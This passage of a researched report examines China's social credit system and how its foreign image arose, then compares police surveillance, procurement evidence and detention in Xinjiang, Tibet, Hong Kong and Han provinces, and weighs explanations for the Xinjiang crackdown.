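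Liu and Rona-Tas checked the penalties against national legal databases and found that laws or regulations already covered 66 per cent of them. The city used the remaining rules, about 90, to punish conduct that no law prohibited. Officials could also change the rules quickly when priorities shifted, as they did with masks.

Government staff faced the closest scrutiny under the scheme. Most rules applied to everybody, but staff could lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to the public, and they had to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion. They also had more ways to gain points than ordinary residents, who depended mostly on small rewards, such as two points for ten hours of volunteering. Rural residents did worst, as the target of 28 per cent of the penalties and only 6 per cent of the reward opportunities, compared with 12 and 48 per cent for urban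 residents.

Rules like these are good evidence of what local officials wanted to encourage and punish, but weaker evidence of how much residents changed their behaviour or how many ended up in class D.

### How Beijing curbed the scores

Other places tried stranger measures. Suining reportedly took points off people who petitioned or posted certain comments online, and Suzhou planned to penalise cheating in computer games. Rongcheng, a small city in Shandong province, became the best-known example abroad. Volunteers there reported neighbours who quarrelled or did not clear snow from their porches.

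Chinese lawyers and legal scholars objected that "credit" should mean paying debts and obeying the law, and that a local office should not restrict people's rights because they had eaten on the underground. Official media also criticised several of the schemes. In July 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, announced that local scores could be used for rewards but not for punishment.

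In December 2020 the State Council went further with guidance that DigiChina translated as *Guiding Opinions Concerning Further Perfecting Structures to Restrain Trust-Breaking* (2020). Any punishment had to rest on a law, a regulation or a central policy document, and its severity had to match the offence. Agencies could blacklist people only for grave violations and had to tell them why beforehand. Blacklists that did not meet the new standards by the end of 2021 were to be abolished.

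Many local governments complied. Wenzhou had already replaced its plans with a rewards-only scheme in 2019, and Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary and limited it to rewards in 2021. When German journalists visited Rongcheng in 2024, nobody there cared about collecting points any more. Compliance took time, though. Meritown introduced its penalty for going without a mask after the planning agency had ruled out punishing people through scores.

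In March 2025, the Party's central office and the State Council's office jointly issued guidelines that kept this approach to individuals. Under the guidelines, *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025), local governments may evaluate people only to decide on rewards, and may not use private information or anything unrelated to credit. The news service Table.Media concluded in *Social Credit System* (2025) that the guidelines still did not amount to a universal score.

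Elsewhere the guidelines expand the system by adding blacklists for the property market, the internet, the labour market and long-term energy contracts, and by calling for closer "credit supervision" of livestreamers and independent social media accounts. They give no criteria for judging a livestreamer's credit, so officials could use this supervision against people who sell fake goods on camera or people who say things officials dislike. So far this is only a plan.

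The plan of March 2026 applies the same limits to company ratings. Ministries have until the end of 2026 to eliminate ratings that local governments created on their own, and no one may use a rating to shut out competitors from other provinces or to cut a company's access to public services. A national law that would define social credit has been in draft since 2022. NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, a page that tracks Chinese legislation, still listed it as not enacted in January 2026.

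### How the error spread

Many foreign journalists read the 2014 outline as a description of a system that would start operating in 2020. They treated a plan as if it were already in use, and they also misread what officials had planned. Translation was part of the problem, since the Chinese term for credit reporting often appears in English as "credit scoring".

Reporters then combined separate systems. Horsley traces much of the confusion to Sesame Credit, which reporters presented as a forerunner of the government's programme. Sesame Credit gave people a numerical score and looked at what they bought, the courts imposed travel bans, and a few towns deducted points for bad behaviour. A reader who saw all three in one article could easily conclude that buying too much beer might get someone banned from trains.

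Chinese officials contributed to the myth by making boasts about data collection that sounded abroad like proof of an all-seeing state. By mid-2020, officials in the 28 cities chosen to demonstrate the system claimed to have collected 10 billion pieces of data, more than 70 for each resident. Large numbers impressed superiors and could lead to promotion. But a single department had supplied 90 per cent of the uploads in Anqing, one of the 28 cities, and many departments in Hefei, another, sent in no more than a hundred items a week.

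The popular image of social credit comes partly from "Nosedive", a 2016 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. In it, people rate one another on their phones after every encounter, and a woman whose average falls loses her seat on a flight. The episode is fiction and isn't about China, but it came out just as the first reports of social credit were circulating, and journalists often compared the two. The confusion had already begun with the plans and pilots, and nobody can say how much the episode added to it.

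On 4 October 2018 the American vice president, Mike Pence, gave the story official backing in a speech on China, calling social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". He also condemned the internment of Uyghurs in that speech, so his listeners heard a false account of social credit and a broadly true account of the internment from the same official source.

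People in China also confuse the different kinds of credit record. An August commentary in the business magazine Caixin, *Can “Credit China” cure every credit problem?* (2026), criticised a well-known economics professor for a video that mixed up government records, bank credit, court blacklists and the ratings on shopping platforms. The writer warned that viewers might take their problem to the wrong office or pay a swindler who offers to clean up their record.

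### What the real system is evidence of

Social credit is useful evidence about how the Chinese bureaucracy handles data when no emergency forces departments to cooperate. After two decades of plans, departments still kept records to themselves, used incompatible formats and exaggerated their results. A Leiden University dissertation on the system, *Trust is good, control is better*, finds that the Party's vision of governing through technology often clashed with competing bureaucratic interests and differences between localities. Anyone who forecasts from Chinese planning documents should expect a similar gap between plans and results, but shouldn't rely on it, because in Xinjiang the regional leadership made the police, village officials and camps work from the same database within about a year.

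Beijing's correction of the scoring schemes is harder to interpret. It shows that Beijing can drop a form of control that lawyers and the public dislike, which counts against the idea that the party-state always uses every tool it has. However, Beijing gave up very little. The scores did nothing for its own security, and they let local officials invent punishments that the centre had not approved. By contrast, when the legality of the camps came into question, Xinjiang's lawmakers changed the rules to fit the camps. MERICS also found that more invasive security platforms had advanced rapidly with far fewer limits than social credit. The episode is therefore fair evidence of how Beijing treats an unpopular tool it can do without, but it offers little evidence about how Beijing would treat one it considers vital.

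Brussee suggests that a universal score is unlikely because most Chinese people give the authorities no trouble, and covert surveillance of the few who do is more efficient than grading everybody. This argument is persuasive as long as watching everybody is expensive, but would become less so if the cost fell. Horsley, writing before most of the curbs, thought a future citizen score could not be ruled out.

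Officials have also used blacklists for political ends. In Inner Mongolia they threatened to blacklist parents who protested against compulsory teaching in Mandarin, and one city blacklisted a person whose online comments had supposedly caused a panic about Covid. Together with Meritown's rules on petitioning, these cases suggest that local officials will turn a general tool against people who annoy them, whatever its designers intended. But the cases are scattered, and the social credit system is weak evidence of total control over the population. It mostly pursues debtors and dishonest companies. Economic planners, regulators and courts run it, and the police have other systems for dissidents and minorities.

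The myth leads to two opposite mistakes. One is to cite the score as proof that the party-state already rules all its citizens by algorithm. A forecast based on that claim estimates what AI would add to a capability the government has never had.

The reports from Xinjiang are supported by leaked police files, court statistics and the testimony of former detainees, none of which depends on the facts about debt lists or Rongcheng's points. It is therefore also a mistake to conclude that these reports are a scare story because the score was one, though Pence's speech made that conclusion easy to draw. Brussee, who debunked the score, insists that China's broader surveillance apparatus is real, and complains that the fictional score has drawn attention away from the people whom real surveillance harms.

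## Testing how far the methods reach beyond Xinjiang

The social credit score is a myth, but China's police surveillance systems are real and cover the whole country. Police in Guangzhou use much the same cameras as police in Kashgar, and both keep lists of people to watch. Two police forces can use the same cameras to watch very different people, so it is a mistake to treat these similarities, as foreign accounts often do, as proof that Xinjiang is a preview of how the party-state intends to rule everyone. Whether it is a preview or an extreme case depends on how officials elsewhere use their equipment, and there is much less evidence about that than about what they buy.

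### The national systems

The oldest of these systems is the Golden Shield, which the Ministry of Public Security began in the late 1990s to computerise and connect police records. SCETV's *How US Tech Created China's Police State*, a broadcast interview, traces it to the authorities' alarm that people could say whatever they wanted online. According to the Associated Press investigation in Fortune, a Chinese defence contractor, Huadi, worked with IBM on the design. Classified blueprints list its targets as alleged terrorists, the banned religious movement Falun Gong, and villagers officials considered troublesome. IBM said it had complied with all laws. Most Falun Gong followers are Han, so digital policing of members of the ethnic majority for political reasons began before the Xinjiang campaign.

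Camera programmes followed. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* describes four of them:

- Safe Cities (2003) began the national push for video surveillance.
- Skynet (2005) promised round-the-clock coverage of main streets, schools and business districts, with 20 million cameras in 16 provinces and cities.
- Smart Cities (2012) added networked sensors, for traffic management as well as policing.
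- Sharp Eyes (2015) extended the cameras to the countryside and aimed to cover all "key public spaces" by the end of 2020.

The police also built data platforms to combine the video with other records. In 2017 Human Rights Watch described "police clouds", provincial systems for pooling data on citizens. Its researcher Maya Wang later told ChinaFile that they had documented equipment purchases but knew much less about whether the data had been combined. The IJOP is Xinjiang's version, and the only one for which leaked documents show a week of flags and how officials responded to them.

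Much of the work still depends on people. Under grid management, local governments divide a city into small areas and pay staff to know the residents and report anything unusual. A former mayor of Guangzhou said in 2016 that an administrator with 200 families could learn the basic facts about each in about three months. In Hotan, each member of a village team had 40 households, a fifth as many.

Police use key-person lists to know whom to look for. One city in Gansu, in the north-west, listed released prisoners, drug users, people with serious mental illness and "key persons who petition". Police in Luchuan, a county in the south, wanted cameras that would compare faces with up to five blacklists and sound a different alarm for each.

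The Yang family, who live in rural Jiangsu, an overwhelmingly Han province, are on such a list. They have been trying to take a land dispute to the central government, and an AP report in Newsday describes how the system flags them for detention whenever they try to go to Beijing. Voice for Tibet's *US tech companies enabled the surveillance and detention of hundreds of thousands*, a repost of AP's text, adds that more than a dozen cameras surround their house and that the government receives their train bookings, purchases and messages. They have tried to go about 20 times in a few years, and masked men have seized them, often before they set off. AP reports that tens of thousands of people are watched this way, while many other Chinese people hardly notice the cameras.

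### What 76,000 procurement notices can show

The best evidence about the country as a whole is ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), by Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg. They collected 76,375 notices, dated from June 2004 to May 2020, from the government's procurement website. Each had to contain a term related to surveillance and come from a body responsible for watching the public, such as a police bureau or a Party political-legal committee. In 22,061 of the notices, officials announced that a company had won the contract. About 7,000 had supplementary documents, and in several hundred of those, officials explained in detail why they wanted the equipment.

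The number of notices grew by nearly 1,900 per cent between 2010 and 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, and authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019 alone. Notices that mentioned Sharp Eyes led to more than 14 billion yuan of spending. The central government paid only part of the cost. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* cites a figure of 3.1 billion yuan in central funds distributed to the programme up to the end of 2017.

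Xiqiao and Shawan, two of the places ChinaFile examined, make a useful comparison. Xiqiao is a town of about 300,000 people in the rich southern province of Guangdong. Its officials planned at least 1,400 cameras, 300 of them for face recognition, at places such as restaurants, kindergartens, bus stations and a martial arts gym. Shawan is a mostly Han county in northern Xinjiang with a little over 200,000 people. A 2017 feasibility study recommended 4,791 cameras there, 70 of them for face recognition.

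Under these plans, Shawan would have had about five times as many cameras per person as Xiqiao, but only about a third as many that recognised faces. But 50 of Shawan's 70 face-recognition cameras were to go in mosques. A count of advanced cameras would make the Guangdong town look more repressive than the Xinjiang county because it leaves out whom the cameras were meant to watch.

Some officials in Han areas wanted even more ambitious tools. In a 2017 notice, police in a district of Harbin, in the north-east, sought software that would track people through their phones, hotel stays and bank transfers. One module was to learn from terrorism cases and then "classify and make predictions about all people". This would have been predictive policing of a whole population, more sophisticated in some respects than the if-then rules in the IJOP app. But the notice is evidence only of a plan, and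 sellers of such software have an incentive to exaggerate what it can do.

Other notices concern Uyghurs outside Xinjiang. Several from Beijing and the southern region of Guangxi were requests for cameras that could identify whether a person was Uyghur, and a county in Fujian, on the south-east coast, wanted to monitor the places where Uyghurs lived. So some of the apparent spread of Xinjiang's methods to the rest of China is surveillance of Uyghurs who have moved there.

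The notices can't show how much the police use the equipment, or how well it works. ChinaFile found more than 8,500 purchasing bodies among the awarded contracts, and no single database that held all the data. Wang said that finding someone who was caught specifically because of these systems was like finding "a needle in the sea". Police detained the lawyer Xu Zhiyong in February 2020 after he had spent nearly two months in hiding without a mobile phone, and nobody outside the police knows whether they used a camera to find him.

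The data are also weakest for Xinjiang, where a comparison most depends on them. Only 176 of the 76,375 notices came from the region, according to ChinaFile, which suspects that officials deleted others after journalists wrote about them. Xinjiang has nearly 2 per cent of China's population but accounts for only 0.2 per cent of the notices, even though they cover the years of its largest build-up. Ranking provinces by the number of notices would therefore wrongly place Xinjiang among the least watched parts of China.

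Other procurement research has similar strengths and limits. Qian, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State*, analysed more than 100,000 bidding documents and concluded that phone trackers were now everywhere. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *AI-tocracy*, found that local governments buy more face-recognition AI after unrest in their area, which suggests that purchases follow perceived threats as well as national plans.

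### A police platform that was still a demonstration

Purchases and plans can look much like a working system. Early in 2026, a researcher who writes as NetAskari found an unsecured police dashboard for tracking foreigners in Zhangjiakou, a skiing city in Hebei, the province around Beijing. NetAskari's *Sharp Eyes* describes entries for train carriages and seat numbers, hotel and hospital visits, petrol purchases, and face photographs from ski-lift gates. OODA Loop's *How China Keeps Tabs on Foreigners* quotes a New York Times report that the dashboard held nearly 12,000 entries, including more than 300 foreign journalists, some of whom had never been to the city.

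*New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) overstates the evidence by presenting the platform as a sign that the system can track anyone. The personal data were real and must have come from someone with access to government records, but the platform was a test version without a live data feed. It gave every person the same risk level, 63 per cent, which was probably a placeholder. By the end nobody seemed to be maintaining it. NetAskari thinks the form was a standard template for every citizen, which is plausible but unproven.

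### The frontier regions in C4ADS's records

*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), the newest large study, published by C4ADS in September, used government and company records from Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, the regions where Beijing is most worried about loyalty. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, give the number of government procurement records as 346,298, although their regional figures add up to 900 more.

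| Region | Records searched | Period |
|---|---:|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 165,940 | December 2013 to January 2026 |
| Xinjiang | 112,077 | September 2020 to April 2025 |
| Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps | 21,572 | June 2022 to April 2025 |
| Tibet | 41,729 | July 2019 to June 2025 |
| Hong Kong | 5,880 | December 2019 to April 2025 |

The Corps is a state organisation, part company and part militia, that governs its own towns and farms in Xinjiang.

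C4ADS searched these records, most of which have nothing to do with surveillance. Introvigne (2026) explains in *The Paper Trail of Repression* that the researchers used 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged any record that contained at least two. In Xinjiang they found 368 contracts this way, about three for every thousand records. Counting 300,000 surveillance purchases would therefore overstate the total by a factor of several hundred.

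Kondi concludes that the same "architecture of surveillance and control" underlies Chinese rule in all four regions, and that police bureaus are the main buyers. The Xinjiang figures give limited support to the second claim, since police bureaus were the listed buyer in only 55 of the 368 flagged contracts, or 15 per cent. They made up about 65 per cent of purchasers in ChinaFile's awarded contracts, but ChinaFile had searched only for bodies with a role in monitoring the public, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

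The study also cannot show whether the frontier differs from the rest of China, because C4ADS chose the four regions for the severity of their surveillance and included no ordinary province for comparison. The Xinjiang records begin in September 2020, after most of the camps had closed, so they miss the build-up of 2016 to 2019. C4ADS warns that the most sensitive contracts may never have been public and that comparisons between regions are only indicative.

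C4ADS also found extensive surveillance purchases in Inner Mongolia. This is its most useful finding for a forecast, because Mongols are not among the "Five Poisons", as Party officials have long called the groups they regard as the greatest threats: Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong, democracy activists and supporters of Taiwanese independence. But nearly four-fifths of Inner Mongolia's residents are Han, so the purchases alone do not show that Mongols are the target.

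### Xinjiang, Tibet and the Han provinces compared

Tibet is the closest parallel to Xinjiang. Kondi notes that many regard it as the prototype and Xinjiang as the larger version. From 2011, when Chen Quanguo became Tibet's Party secretary, the authorities posted teams of officials to every village and built small "convenience police stations" in the towns. Chen took both methods to Xinjiang. International Campaign for Tibet's *Long march to perfecting the state of surveillance in China* (2020) puts the two regions at "the same extreme end of the surveillance spectrum". Turquoise Roof and Tibet Watch's *Weaponising Big Data* finds clear parallels in how police at checkpoints search phones, and Namgyal (2026), in *Digital Surveillance in Tibet*, infers a "highly integrated" system from procurement records. All of these come from groups that campaign on or specialise in Tibet, and procurement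 records are poor evidence of integration, but the police stations and village teams are well documented.

| | Xinjiang | Tibet | Han-majority provinces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | All Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims | Tibetans generally, with extra attention to monks and nuns | Key persons, petitioners and newcomers |
| Street checkpoints and small police posts | Very dense from 2016, fewer checkpoints now | Common | Rare outside the pandemic |
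| Officials assigned to homes | One to 40 households in Hotan | Teams in every village | One to about 200 families in Guangzhou |
| Mass detention without trial | Several hundred thousand to just over a million people in 2018 | Waves of detention, with no reliable total | No comparable camps |

Two people can have very different experiences at the same checkpoint. Vera Zhou, a student at an American university, had been in a re-education camp in Xinjiang and needed permission to leave her police precinct. She is Hui but could pass for Han. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how she would walk past the scanners, pretending to be a rich Han student who had forgotten her identity card. One day in 2019 she forgot to pretend and scanned her card, which set off an alarm.

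Court statistics give a rough measure of how unusual Xinjiang was. In 2017, prosecutors there charged about 88 people per 10,000 residents, not counting anyone held in a camp. Prosecutors in the rest of China charged roughly 1.5 million people, or about 11 per 10,000, so Xinjiang's rate was eight times as high. By 2021 it had fallen to 17, compared with 12 elsewhere. The 2021 figure leaves out people already serving long sentences, but the drop shows that the extreme rate belonged to a particular campaign.

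The difference in total custody was much larger. Konasheher had about 12.5 per cent of its minority adults in custody in 2018. China's prisons held about 1.7 million sentenced people around that time, or 0.15 per cent of the country's adults. Even if counting people in detention centres doubled the national share, Konasheher's would be some 40 times as high. Nobody can make the same comparison for Tibet, which has no equivalent of the Konasheher files. Human Rights Watch reported that in 2012 the authorities sent hundreds of Tibetans for re-education when they returned from the Dalai Lama's teachings in India, but researchers have not found a camp network in Tibet as large as Xinjiang's.

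Hong Kong complicates any contrast between how the state treats Han and minorities, because more than nine in ten of its people are ethnically Chinese. Tatlow and Feng report that the authorities have punished nearly 2,000 people for political crimes since the mass protests of 2019, or about three in every 10,000 residents. The police have also bought new fingerprint systems, and Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) covers a plan for an AI "City Brain". Being Chinese did not protect people who openly challenged the government. But the authorities mostly charged individuals for things they said or did, and did not intern whole age groups in case they became disloyal.

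On this comparison, Xinjiang was an extreme case of a national approach. Officials use preventive repression throughout China, but in the Han provinces they apply it to people on a list, whereas in Xinjiang they applied it to entire peoples. ChinaFile also identifies the choice of targets as the crucial difference. The boundary between the two treatments is a political decision, so officials could move it without buying new equipment. Two events in 2022 are the best evidence of what happens when officials use these tools against ordinary Han citizens.

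### Red codes for bank depositors in Zhengzhou

In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan, a central province of almost 100 million people, stopped hundreds of thousands of customers from withdrawing their savings. The banks had attracted depositors from all over China through online platforms. Some protested in May in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and others planned to join them in mid-June.

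Everyone in China then needed a health code, a phone app that used travel, test and contact records to show whether its owner might have Covid. A green code allowed people into trains, shops and offices, while a red one meant quarantine. Each place ran its own version. When depositors arrived in Zhengzhou and scanned the local code, their health codes turned red, although they had tested negative and had not been near an outbreak. Other people at the station kept their green codes. Depositors who scanned a picture of the Zhengzhou code while in another province also got red codes. Police held some of those who had travelled to Zhengzhou under guard and sent them home.

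The story spread quickly online. Even Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, warned that health codes must serve only to control the epidemic. On 22 June the city's disciplinary commission announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without authorisation. Of these, 446 had come to Zhengzhou and 871 had not. The commission punished five people, none of whom faced a criminal charge. The most senior, Feng Xianbin, a deputy head of the city's political-legal committee, lost his posts. Another official was demoted, and three received formal demerits.

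The case is alarming evidence of how far the methods reach. A few city officials stopped more than a thousand named people from moving about, including people in other provinces, without a judge or a police operation. They needed only a list of depositors and control of a database built for another purpose. Most of the targets were ordinary savers with no record of opposition.

The case also shows a real but narrow restraint. Hundreds of millions of people depended on the same code and could easily imagine the same thing happening to them, and Beijing needed them to keep trusting the code. The commission objected that the officials had acted on their own authority, so it is unclear whether it would have objected to an order from above. Officials in Xinjiang had the opposite incentives. Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county, released more than 7,000 people from the camps, and according to the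 Xinjiang Papers, the authorities removed and prosecuted him partly for doing so.

The depositors eventually got to Zhengzhou, and on 10 July about a thousand of them gathered outside the local branch of the central bank. Men in plain clothes beat some of them and dragged them onto buses while uniformed police looked on. The next day regulators said they would start repaying customers who had up to 50,000 yuan in the banks, and they raised the limit in stages over the summer. Within a month the authorities had tried surveillance, violence and repayment on the same group, and repayment did the most to end the protests.

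### Tracing the blank-paper protesters

Four months later the government faced a much larger challenge. On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people, all of them Uyghurs by most accounts. Much of the city had been under lockdown for more than three months, and many people believed that Covid barriers had trapped the victims and delayed the fire engines, which officials denied. Residents of Urumqi, most of them Han, marched the next evening. By the weekend crowds had gathered in Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu, Wuhan and other cities and on dozens of campuses. Many held up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say. In Shanghai some called for Xi Jinping to step down.

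The surveillance systems did not prevent any of this. Key-person lists work best against people like the Yangs, whom the police already know, but most of these protesters were young people with no political record. They also moved faster than officials could. The protests are evidence against the idea that China's cameras and data platforms had already made collective action by the majority impossible.

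The systems were much better at finding people afterwards. Within days, police in Beijing were telephoning people whose phones had been near the protest to ask what they had been doing there. One man got a call even though he had covered his face and changed his jacket. In Shanghai, officers stopped pedestrians and searched their phones for VPNs and foreign apps such as Telegram, both of which are on the IJOP's list of suspect tools. Such searches had been routine in Urumqi for years, and for a short time Han residents of China's richest city faced them too. Police then filled the protest sites with patrols, and the crowds did not return.

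On 7 December the government abandoned most of the controls that the protesters had opposed, and in January it ended quarantine for travellers from abroad. It is hard to say how much the protests contributed, because Beijing had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, infections were at a record high and out of control, and the lockdowns were damaging the economy. The protests probably affected the timing of the change more than its direction. Still, the government's response shows that the party-state can give in on a policy while pursuing the people who demanded the change. Officials never acknowledged that the protesters had been right, or even that the protests had influenced them.

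Police questioned many people and released most of them within a day or so. Human rights groups estimated that more than a hundred were held for longer, but there is no official count. Cao Zhixin, an editor at a Beijing university press, and three other young women spent about four months in detention before being released on bail. Chen Pinlin, who made a documentary about the Shanghai protest and published it a year later, received three and a half years in prison.

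Kamile Wayit, a 19-year-old Uyghur studying in Henan, shared a video of the protests online, according to Uyghur activists. She had not organised a protest or made a film. Police detained her in December 2022 when she went home to Xinjiang for the holidays, and a court sentenced her to three years for promoting extremism. A handful of cases can't establish a sentencing pattern, but hers suggests that a Uyghur could be imprisoned for much less than a Han protester could.

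## Choosing between explanations of the crackdown

A Uyghur student could go to prison for less than a Han protester because officials had treated her whole people as suspect since 2017. A forecast depends heavily on their reasons. If they feared terrorism, better surveillance might lead them to ease the crackdown, because they could find the few dangerous people and leave everyone else alone. If they wanted Uyghurs to stop being a separate people, better surveillance would help them achieve that. If the severity came from Xi Jinping, or from local officials trying to please their superiors, the forecast depends on who rules and what that person rewards.

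### Security

Beijing says it faced a terrorist movement and stopped it by acting early. The State Council Information Office's *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang* (2019) has a chapter on giving prevention top priority. According to HSToday, the government counted thousands of attacks in the region between 1990 and the end of 2016. New Lines Institute's *The Evolution of China’s ‘Preventive Counterterrorism’ in Xinjiang* describes the reasoning: the state looks for early signs of radicalisation and educates people at risk before they attack anyone. The government's *Vocational Education and Training in Xinjiang* (August 2019) compares terrorism and extremism to a "malignant tumor" that any responsible government has to remove.

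The official case also rests on development. The State Council Information Office's *CPC Guidelines for Governing Xinjiang in the New Era* (2025) has chapters on stability, "high-quality development", and uniting the Chinese nation as one community. According to China Daily's summary, Xinjiang has moved from chaos to stability, but stability is still a top priority and the fight against terrorism continues in a "regular manner". So although Beijing justifies the measures as a response to an emergency, it does not promise to end them when the emergency is over.

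In a 2020 article, "Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression", Sheena Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici argued that China's leaders wanted to keep terrorism from entering the country "via radicalized transnational Uyghur networks", and that other scholars had overlooked this motive. From 2014 to 2016 there were reports of Uyghurs in contact with militants in South-East Asia and the Middle East, and groups linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State threatened to attack China. If leaders believed that religious extremism was the basis of terrorism, the only reliable way to prevent it was to change how people thought, which would mean re-educating far more people than the police could ever suspect of a crime.

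This claim is more careful than Beijing's. As quoted in *Counterterrorism or Cultural Genocide?* (2020), a critique in the *Made in China Journal*, the three scholars call the fear of foreign links a significant contributing factor in the change, and they allow that the leaders may have misjudged the threat or used it as rhetoric. They also conclude that foreign governments might achieve more by treating the crackdown as counterterrorism policy than by objecting on human rights grounds.

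### Assimilation

On the second view, the party-state wants minorities to merge into a single Chinese nation, and terrorism gave it a reason to do this faster. In *Xinjiang*, the historian Adeeb Khalid traces the campaign to ideas of nation and empire that go back several centuries.

James Leibold, in *The Spectre of Insecurity*, describes a 2011 proposal by two Chinese academics, Hu Angang and Hu Lianhe, for a "second generation of ethnic policies". They wanted China to replace the Soviet model of separate identities and autonomous regions with a "melting-pot". Moderate officials protested. In September 2014 Xi told a national conference on ethnic affairs to keep to the existing path, but also to "discard the dross and select the essence" of minority cultures. In 2018 Hu Lianhe, who had argued for assimilation at home, defended the camps on security grounds before the UN committee on racial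 discrimination, describing them as places where radicalised people "acquire employment skills and legal knowledge".

The critique of Greitens and her colleagues lists measures that counterterrorism explains poorly. Officials destroyed graves, stopped schools from teaching in Uyghur, encouraged Han men to marry Uyghur women and singled out intellectuals. Some reportedly made Uyghurs eat pork and drink alcohol during Ramadan. A defender could call much of this prevention too, but the critique argues persuasively that if preventive repression includes destroying a culture whenever that might stop a militant, the term no longer distinguishes one explanation from the other.

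The suppression of Falun Gong is the closest precedent. Falun Gong is a movement of meditation and spiritual teaching that had tens of millions of followers when the Party banned it in 1999. A Party security agency called the 610 Office ran the suppression. The 610 Office's staff developed a method called "transformation through education", the term officials later used in Xinjiang. The staff made believers watch propaganda films, renounce their faith and then help break other believers, and they tortured many who refused.

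*The Learning Curve*, a Jamestown Foundation paper by Sarah Cook of the American rights monitor Freedom House, describes close similarities between the campaigns in Xinjiang and against Falun Gong. A 2014 study found 449 "legal education centers" across China that held people outside the court system. In 2010 the city of Hefei planned to register known Falun Gong practitioners by name and to transform 70 per cent of them within three years. The warden of a labour camp in Henan told a detainee that the camp would receive 10,000 yuan for each successful conversion. Zenz found that officials in Xinjiang used the same term for a detainee as in the Falun Gong campaign, "re-education person".

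Cook also traces the careers of four officials. Chen Quanguo held senior posts in Henan and Hebei during the campaign against Falun Gong, though she concedes that his role in it is hard to establish. Fu Zhenghua had led the 610 Office and visited Xinjiang in 2015. Cook writes that he was minister of justice when the region's justice department ordered the first training centres in February 2017, but he was not appointed until March 2018. The shared methods are therefore better evidence of a precedent than the shared personnel.

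The party-state built a system of extralegal re-education for Falun Gong, a mostly Han group that had no terrorists, which weakens the common beliefs that the crackdown in Xinjiang required terrorism or a different ethnicity. The earlier system covered a much smaller share of the population than Xinjiang's, because officials targeted practitioners and left their neighbours alone. It mostly failed to change minds, and hundreds of thousands of practitioners later published statements withdrawing what they had said under torture.

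### Xi Jinping and Chen Quanguo

The argument that the crackdown was mainly the result of leaders' decisions rests on the leaked Xinjiang Papers. Xi toured the region in April 2014, weeks after the killings in Kunming. According to *The Xinjiang Papers*, The New York Times' account of the leak, he privately called for a struggle that showed "absolutely no mercy", using the "organs of dictatorship". Attacks in other countries and the American withdrawal from Afghanistan had added to the leadership's fears. *Evidence of the Chinese Central Government's Knowledge* (Zenz, 2021) adds that Xi likened Islamic extremism to a virus that would take a period of painful treatment to remove.

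A month later Xi spoke again at a national meeting on Xinjiang, as did the premier, Li Keqiang, and Yu Zhengsheng, another member of the top leadership. Zenz (2021), in *The Xinjiang Papers*, introduces these speeches as a single document. The Irish Times' *Leaked papers link Xinjiang crackdown with China leadership* reports that in the leaked documents the leaders called for re-education and relocation to correct what they saw as an imbalance between Uyghurs and Han. Fear of attacks alone would not make the ratio of Uyghurs to Han a problem, so the speeches support the assimilation explanation as well as the security one.

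VOA quotes another of Xi's instructions from 2014: "Those who should be seized should be seized". Chen's order three years later to round up all who should be rounded up echoes it. David Tobin (2022), in *The "Xinjiang Papers"*, reads the sequence as a chain of command in which Xi set the policy and closely supervised its execution. But Xi went on to mention people who should be sentenced, which suggests arrests and trials more than camps. The Times also reported that Xi told officials to respect Uyghurs' right to worship and rejected proposals to eradicate Islam. The speeches show that Xi wanted harsh measures, but not whether he already had mass internment in mind.

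Xi's role is less in doubt by June 2018. ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister’s Speech Describes Xi Jinping’s Direction of Mass Detentions* concludes from Zhao Kezhi's leaked speech that Xi knew about the re-education campaign and actively supported it.

Chen supplied the methods. He arrived in Xinjiang with a reputation for keeping order, called for a "clenched fist" and said stability was the only goal. Leibold describes a five-year timetable for reaching "comprehensive stability", and speeches full of praise for Xi. In October 2017, about six months after the camps began to fill, Chen joined the Politburo, the Party's 25-member leadership.

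### Bureaucratic incentives

A campaign can also grow beyond what anyone intended because officials find it safer to do too much than too little. Tobin explains that Chinese officials depend on their superiors for their posts, so questioning an order can end a career. Leibold adds that the Party promotes officials for "stability maintenance," especially in frontier regions. The detention quotas also encouraged officials to do too much.

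Rivalry among senior officials added to the pressure. Chen had risen in a faction close to Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, which gave him a reason to prove his loyalty to Xi. Chen's predecessor in Xinjiang, Zhang Chunxian, had been a protégé of Zhou Yongkang, the security chief whom Xi purged. In March 2018, the Party's United Front Work Department took control of the two bodies in Beijing that favoured a softer line on minorities and religion.

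That same month the Party expelled Wang Yongzhi and a second county secretary, Gu Wensheng, for failing to carry out the policy in full. By April officials in the regional agriculture department had studied Wang's errors at a Party meeting, and by December the lesson was online for the whole region. Since even the agriculture department studied the case, every official in the region probably understood that leniency would be punished.

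In *Innovating Repression*, Zenz concludes from internal documents that this pressure led the authorities to detain far more Uyghurs than they had planned. He compares this to how local officials over-enforced the zero-Covid rules. Newsweek quotes him describing the process as "centrally steered yet locally conducted". These incentives explain the scale of the detentions much better than they explain why Uyghurs were the target, because officials in Henan and Guangdong worked under the same promotion system but did not send ordinary Han villagers to camps en masse.

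### Why 2017 and not 2014

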